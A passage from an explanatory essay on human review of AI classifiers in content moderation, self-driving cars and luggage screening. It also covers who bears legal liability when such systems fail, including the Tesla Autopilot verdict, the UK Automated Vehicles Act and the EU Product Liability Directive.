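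*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) uses a simpler version, which compares the expected loss from the AI with that from the person and doesn't count the person's time. In the experiment, people decided for themselves when to rely on the AI. They first worked through selected examples, with feedback on where the AI was strong and weak, and wrote down a lesson from each. About half of them correctly identified the kind of question on which the AI tended to fail, and their results improved. That is encouraging for a short course, even though about half the participants didn't identify the weakness.

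The deferral rule needs a trustworthy p, because if a scanner wrongly rates a strange object as harmless with high confidence, the bag won't be sent to a human. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) proposes a method for cases where nobody knows in advance how reliable the AI is on each kind of task. The method uses human checks to learn this during operation, and directs a fixed budget of checks to the tasks that turn out to need them most. Humans still have to check some cases that look safe.

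When software passes a case to a person, it may be better not to show the software's guess. In an experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, people judging ambiguous phrases did seven percentage points worse with no suggestion than with a correct one, but 27 points better than with a wrong one. They also rated the software as no less competent or trustworthy when it sometimes gave no answer.

### Deciding in advance where to trust the model

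A platform with millions of comments can't ask a person about each one. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, proposed that a moderator decide in advance when to trust a classifier. The moderator tries the classifier on past comments and writes rules for this, such as trusting it on comments that contain a particular insult. The platform then acts on a comment only if it matches a rule and the classifier labels it toxic.

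Lai and colleagues recruited 240 online workers, who each had to write at least ten such rules. Some worked with comments from Wikipedia, the source of the classifier's training data, and others with comments from Reddit, which it had not been trained on. A comparison group wrote the kind of keyword rules that many volunteer moderators on Reddit use, which flag every comment containing a given word.

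On both sites, adding the workers' rules to the classifier meant that a larger share of the flagged comments were really toxic. On Wikipedia, the combination also beat ordinary keyword rules. For example, "you" is useless as a banned word, but the classifier was good at telling when a comment used it to attack someone. On Reddit, where the classifier was much weaker, the combination did no better than keywords alone. Raising the classifier's threshold wouldn't have solved the problem, since even at 0.93 only 58% of its flags were right.

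Explanations helped people write rules faster, but the rules were no better. A list of the words the classifier relied on most led some people to choose common swear words. These were a poor guide on Reddit, where the list slightly lowered people's results.

The method gives people control when they have time to think, and they can write different rules for different communities. But it ignores any comment that no rule covers, so the study provides little evidence about toxic comments that the method misses. The rules can also select the kinds of comments that the classifier tends to misjudge. One comment that it wrongly called toxic came from a Pakistani gamer who was complaining about being banned for using a word they had used for 14 years without offending anyone. A rule based on that word would not have prevented the mistake.

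### What a reviewer needs

A human check first requires enough time. A moderator who reviews 1,000 posts in an eight-hour shift has under 29 seconds for each, including those in dialect. Attention also runs out, and European rules give luggage officers a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of screening. Remote workers cannot help fast enough while a car is moving, but it is sensible to use them after a crash. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a Waymo that hit a student in Santa Monica braked without help, and a remote worker then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

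Reviewers also need information that the software didn't have, or they will tend to repeat its mistakes. For a post, this might be the author's explanation or the conversation around it. Reviewers should know what kinds of mistake the software makes and find out afterwards which of their own decisions were right. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites evidence that asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice can reduce over-reliance. Splitting a question into parts may help too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who answered separate parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers didn't show the same pattern of over-reliance. Both methods are slower, so a company that has cut its review teams, as Meta's employees say theirs has, will find them hard to use.

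The reviewer's authority should match the risk. An officer needs the power to search a bag that the software has cleared, without being reprimanded if it turns out to be harmless, but not the power to let a flagged bag through unsearched. Similarly, a remote worker could be allowed to keep a car waiting but need a colleague's agreement to send it past a bus. Someone above them must also be able to switch the software off, as the tracing condition implies. Otherwise, a reviewer who sees the same mistake 50 times a day can correct each instance but can't stop it from recurring.

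An organisation can test whether its reviewers are a real safeguard by inserting cases that it knows the software got wrong and counting how many the reviewers correct, as airports do with fictional threats. If the reviewers correct four in ten, and the classifier alone misses 5% of harmful cases, the two together will miss 3%. Anyone deciding how much to delegate should use the combined figure.

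## Who pays and who is sanctioned when a classifier fails?

An airport can find out how many dangerous bags get past its software and officers together, but someone still has to answer for those bags. Courts and regulators can often decide who is responsible without understanding the model. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) recounts how Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$812. The tribunal didn't need to work out why the chatbot was wrong, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

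Medsker and Virmani think Moffatt's case was unusually easy. He could quantify his loss, it had a single cause, and a suitable tribunal was available. Cases involving crashes, deleted posts or missed bombs usually lack at least one of these features.

### One crash under three kinds of law

Suppose a driverless taxi turns across a cycle lane at dusk and hits a cyclist, breaking her leg. The logs show that the software labelled her as part of a parked van, and nobody can explain why.

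If she sues for negligence, she has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the crash. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the standard as a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a second sensor costs $500 per car and lowers each car's lifetime chance of a $1 million injury by one in 1,000. It is worth $1,000 per car, so the company should have fitted it. The cyclist could prove that much from test results, without opening the network. The harder part is proving that the second sensor would have led this software to recognise her that evening.

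In a product liability claim, an injured cyclist doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but she does have to show that a defect in the car injured her. Florida's courts use two tests for a defective design. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Opacity mainly makes the second test harder to meet, because no engineer can find the faulty number among the classifier's millions and propose a better one. An expert might instead show that a rival's car recognises the cyclist in the same scene.

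To penalise a company, a regulator may need to show only that its car broke a rule, for instance by failing to give way, regardless of why it did so or whether anyone was hurt. But if the company pays the penalty to the state, an injured cyclist may get nothing from it.

| | What someone has to prove | What opacity makes hard | Who usually gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the injury | Linking a careless choice to one output | The injured person |
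| Product liability | A defect that caused the injury | Showing which design would have been safer | The injured person |
| Regulation | A broken rule | Little, if people can see the breach from outside | The state |

### A third of the blame for Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee drove his Tesla through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs a driver to watch the road. Tesla argued that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator.

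The case reached the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), where one of the plaintiffs' experts said the car's video data showed it had detected the stop sign, the Chevrolet and Angulo. Yet it didn't brake or warn McGee in time. A second expert couldn't tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own. The plaintiffs' lawyers called the relationship between the two systems "opaque" and blamed its complex algorithms.

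Judge Beth Bloom let the design claim go to a jury because experts had described two defects that anyone could examine without interpreting the network: Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads outside its operating domain, and the car did too little to make sure they were paying attention. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reports that she dismissed two other claims, for a manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation. She also let the jury consider whether Tesla had given enough warning, partly because owners might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

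In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and set total compensation at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged only the person behind the wheel, whereas this jury also blamed the company that had designed the job of supervising the car.

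In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. In November, Tesla was still asking the appeal court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

Tesla could owe much less even if it loses on liability. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court either to clear Tesla or to limit punitive damages to three times the company's share of the compensation. Under that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million. Tesla (2025) had asked the trial court to cut the overall compensation to $69 million and cap punitive damages at its share of that amount, which would bring what it owes to about $46 million.

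The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented this crash. The Chamber says companies will stop adding safety features if those that add one have to pay for not adding more. It also warns that automatic braking for hazards outside a car's lane would make cars stop suddenly for no reason, and that the cars behind might hit them.

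The point about braking is good, since Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms. The argument against limiting where Autopilot works is weaker. The plaintiffs said that Cadillac already restricted its own system to the roads it was designed for, and the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017. The Chamber may be right that few cars had such limits, but a common practice can still be unreasonably dangerous.

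If the appeal court decides that McGee alone caused the crash, other companies will have a stronger reason to keep a supervising driver in the car. Medsker and Virmani warn that required human checks often work as "liability shields".

### Britain names the responsible company in advance

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* avoids much of this argument by requiring every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the company that developed the car or its software. That company has general responsibility for making sure the car can still drive itself safely and legally.

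While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is only a "user-in-charge" and isn't legally responsible for how it drives. If the car runs a red light while she is reading, she has committed no offence. The government can order the company to prevent similar violations and to compensate road users for any loss or inconvenience, and can also impose a penalty on the company. In deciding whether the car broke the law, officials must proceed as if nobody could prove anything about a driver's state of mind, so they don't need to argue about what knowledge to attribute to the software.

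The user loses her immunity if the car signals her to take over and she doesn't do so within a set period. She also loses it if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself in places or conditions the authorisation doesn't cover. The immunity never applies to unpaid tolls. If prosecutors charge her, she has to prove that the car was driving itself, so she may depend on data that the company holds.

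An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. If an insured car injures someone while driving itself, the insurer pays and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* expects this to remain the basis of civil liability. The cyclist with the broken leg could claim without proving a defect, leaving that to the insurer if it wanted to recover its money from the manufacturer. The insurer has experts and can learn from many similar claims.

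The 2024 Act protects no users yet, because the government can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve a statement of safety principles. The government published a draft on 17 June 2026, and consultation on it closed on 9 September. The Act should be fully in force in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a tougher standard than the average driver in Waymo's comparison.

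### Citing a car with no driver

Driverless cars already make thousands of trips a day in California. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. The company must forward the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours, or within 24 in some cases, and its permit may be at risk if it doesn't, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026).

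The DMV then investigates and decides what the company must fix. The company risks much more than the price of a traffic ticket. If it can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

The new rules also let the DMV limit a fleet's size, speed, locations and the weather in which it drives, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Such limits suit opaque systems because officials can respond to a pattern of failures before anyone has found the cause. The DMV used this kind of restriction in November when it banned Waymo from freeways.

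Before a company can offer rides commercially, it must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. This is very little evidence of safety, because by the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would be compatible with a rate of up to 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. The company must also submit a safety case, which ought to count for much more than the mileage.

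### What a wrongly silenced user can recover

The man in Marseille whose joke was removed would have almost no claim if he lived in Chicago. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and what the platforms remove. The First Amendment often provides a second defence, because the Supreme Court has treated some moderation as a platform's own expression. Neither defence depends on how well the classifier works.

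In 2025 Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Donald Trump's lawsuit over his suspended accounts. But no court had ruled that Meta owed him anything, and people, not a classifier, had decided to suspend him.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a platform from liability for a user's illegal post only if the platform doesn't know about the post or acts quickly once it finds out. A platform doesn't lose this protection by voluntarily looking for illegal posts, but it is less clear whether a high classifier score counts as knowledge.

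A conditional exemption can encourage platforms to delete too much. Suppose someone reports a post, and the platform's lawyers expect a loss of €10,000 if an illegal post stays up and €50 if a lawful one comes down. Under the cost rule for thresholds, the platform minimizes its expected loss by deleting any reported post with more than about a 0.5% chance of being illegal. The Act's requirements to give reasons and handle complaints make wrongful deletion more expensive, but probably not enough to make the two losses equal.

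US law creates less of this pressure, except in areas such as copyright and federal crimes. Since May 2026 the Take It Down Act has also required platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, intimate images published without consent.

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, whose revenue in 2024 was about $164.5 billion, the limit would be nearly $10 billion. The money wouldn't go to people whose posts had been removed. The first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for X's paid blue ticks, its advertising records and its treatment of researchers who wanted data, not for wrongful deletions.

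Users can seek compensation if a platform's breach of the Act causes them a loss, but most deleted posts have no obvious monetary value. In 2024 a court in Amsterdam ruled in favour of Danny Mekić, whose account X had made harder to find after he shared criticism of a proposed law on child abuse material. It found that X had broken its contract with him and had failed to explain the restriction properly. His only loss with an obvious monetary value was part of his subscription fee. The man in Marseille can probably hope for no more than getting his post back with an explanation.

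### Who answers for a missed bomb

If a bomb gets through screening and injures passengers on an international flight, the airline will usually have to pay first, even if it had no part in running the checkpoint. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is liable for the first 151,880 special drawing rights per passenger (a little over $200,000) even if it proves that it took care. It can avoid paying anything above that by showing that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was entirely to blame. The airline can try to recover what it pays from the airport, the screening company or the scanner's manufacturer.

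Opacity needn't prevent courts from finding fault in luggage screening either. After a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988, a New York jury found the airline guilty of wilful misconduct. Pan Am had X-rayed bags transferred from other airlines instead of matching each one to a passenger on board. The families didn't have to show why nobody had recognised the bomb on a screen, because the airline had chosen a weaker procedure.

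Proving that a scanner was defective would be harder. Its manufacturer could reply that the bomb was one of the 5% it was expected to miss. To challenge that, a passenger would need to know what detection rate the standard requires and whether the scanner achieved it, but governments keep both secret. Even a perfectly readable model wouldn't help her without the test results.

The state may be liable for failures at the checkpoint. In 2022 a higher regional court in Frankfurt ordered the German government to compensate passengers who had missed a flight because security took too long. In the US, passengers can sue the federal government if a screening officer is negligent, but the law protects officials' policy judgements. A judge might well treat the choice of scanner or threshold as a policy judgement, although that choice affects far more bags than one officer's mistake.

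US manufacturers of security equipment have special protection under the SAFETY Act. Congress passed it after the attacks of September 2001 because it worried that the fear of ruinous lawsuits would keep companies from selling such equipment. The Department of Homeland Security can "designate" a product, which limits the seller's liability after a terrorist attack to an agreed amount of insurance and rules out punitive damages. If the department also "certifies" the product, courts presume that the seller has a complete defence unless a victim proves fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the department.

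This replaces a trial after an attack with an official review beforehand. Officials could be better than a jury at catching a weak classifier, since they can see secret test data that a jury never will. But if they approve a bad product, victims may get little compensation and no public account of what went wrong. A designation can lapse if the seller significantly changes the product without approval, so a company that retrains its software has a good reason to tell the department.

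### Evolv's promises

Evolv, which makes walk-through scanners for schools and stadiums, has advertised a SAFETY Act designation in its press releases. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, accused the company of falsely claiming that its AI scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items.

The FTC cited an October 2022 incident in which a school's scanners failed to detect a seven-inch knife, which someone then used to stab a student. The school made the scanners more sensitive, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%. The FTC could compare the company's advertising with the evidence for it without knowing how the scanner had classified the knife.

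Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It had to stop making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but it paid no fine, and the injured student received nothing from the settlement. A company that had advertised the same scanner honestly, disclosing its misses and false alarms, would have faced little risk of this kind of case.

### Europe's new rules on defective products

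The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with opacity more directly. It treats software as a product, and it covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A cyclist hit by a new driverless taxi in Marseille could proceed as follows:

1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence.
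2. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the taxi was defective.
3. If it discloses everything and the case is still too complex for her to prove, she needs to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, was likely. The court then presumes it.
4. The manufacturer can try to prove the presumption wrong.

The court will also presume a defect if the taxi obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. She might not need the third step, because turning into a clearly visible cyclist looks like an obvious malfunction.

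Under these rules, a company can't benefit as easily from nobody understanding its software. Manufacturers may object that they will sometimes pay for crashes their products didn't cause, and they are probably right. But the company is better able than the cyclist to show what caused a crash, because it designed the taxi and can rerun the scene.

A manufacturer also can't avoid liability by showing that its own later update introduced the defect, which matters for faults like the one that made Waymo's cars drive past school buses. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may limit this. Manufacturers could raise this defence for the unforeseeable failures Matthias describes, but they would have to show that no available test could have revealed the fault, which is much harder than showing that their own tests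 didn't.

The directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. A passenger injured by a bomb that a scanner missed could use it to claim against the scanner's manufacturer. It offers no compensation for a needless search, and it will rarely help someone whose post a classifier wrongly removed.

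A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people bring claims based on fault. If a company had broken a duty of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. Medsker and Virmani note that the EU has withdrawn the proposal. If a moderation system treats speakers of one dialect unfairly, those speakers will have to prove under each country's law that the company's breach caused the system's output.

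### What the AI Act leaves to other laws

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI don't apply directly to any of the three systems. The text adopted in 2024 lists the EU's laws on vehicle approval and civil aviation security in Section B of Annex I. For products under those laws, the Act's rules on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight don't bind manufacturers directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules for each sector. The requirements for luggage scanners therefore depend on aviation security rules, parts of which are secret.

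Content moderation isn't on the AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses in Annex III. That list includes systems for sorting job applicants and for influencing elections, but deciding which political posts stay up doesn't by itself qualify a system as high-risk. The Digital Services Act fills much of this gap for large platforms, but it regulates procedures and risks and sets no minimum accuracy for classifiers.

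Amendments in 2026 also postponed most of the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028, part of what Medsker and Virmani call a "regulatory retreat". The delay matters less for content moderation, driving and luggage screening than for other uses, because the duties would mostly have applied to them through other laws anyway.

### Paid, but not told why

Compensation and an explanation of what went wrong often go to different people, or only one of them is provided. A British cyclist hit by a self-driving car may get her money from an insurer within months, but if the insurer and the manufacturer then settle privately, she may never learn why the car turned into her. The 2024 Act partly addresses this by creating inspectors who can investigate incidents and report their findings, though they won't investigate every injury.

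Benavides' family learned far more, because Tesla fought the case to a verdict and experts had to explain the car's data in open court, but it took them more than six years. A quick settlement would have saved them much of that time, but the public would have heard much less about Autopilot. Court-ordered disclosure under the new EU directive may help a claimant win, but the court can keep trade secrets confidential, so other cyclists won't necessarily learn about the fault.

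In content moderation, by contrast, the man in Marseille has a right to an explanation under European law but will probably receive no money. The explanation may name the rule without showing why the classifier flagged him for breaking it. In the US, he would have no general right to an explanation or to money.

Answerability is weakest in luggage screening. After an attack, victims may receive at least some money because the airline is liable, even though it never chose the scanner. The manufacturer relies on its certificate, and the government keeps the test results secret. All three may have defensible reasons for saying nothing, and a victim's family could find that nobody has to tell them what the scanner was known to miss.
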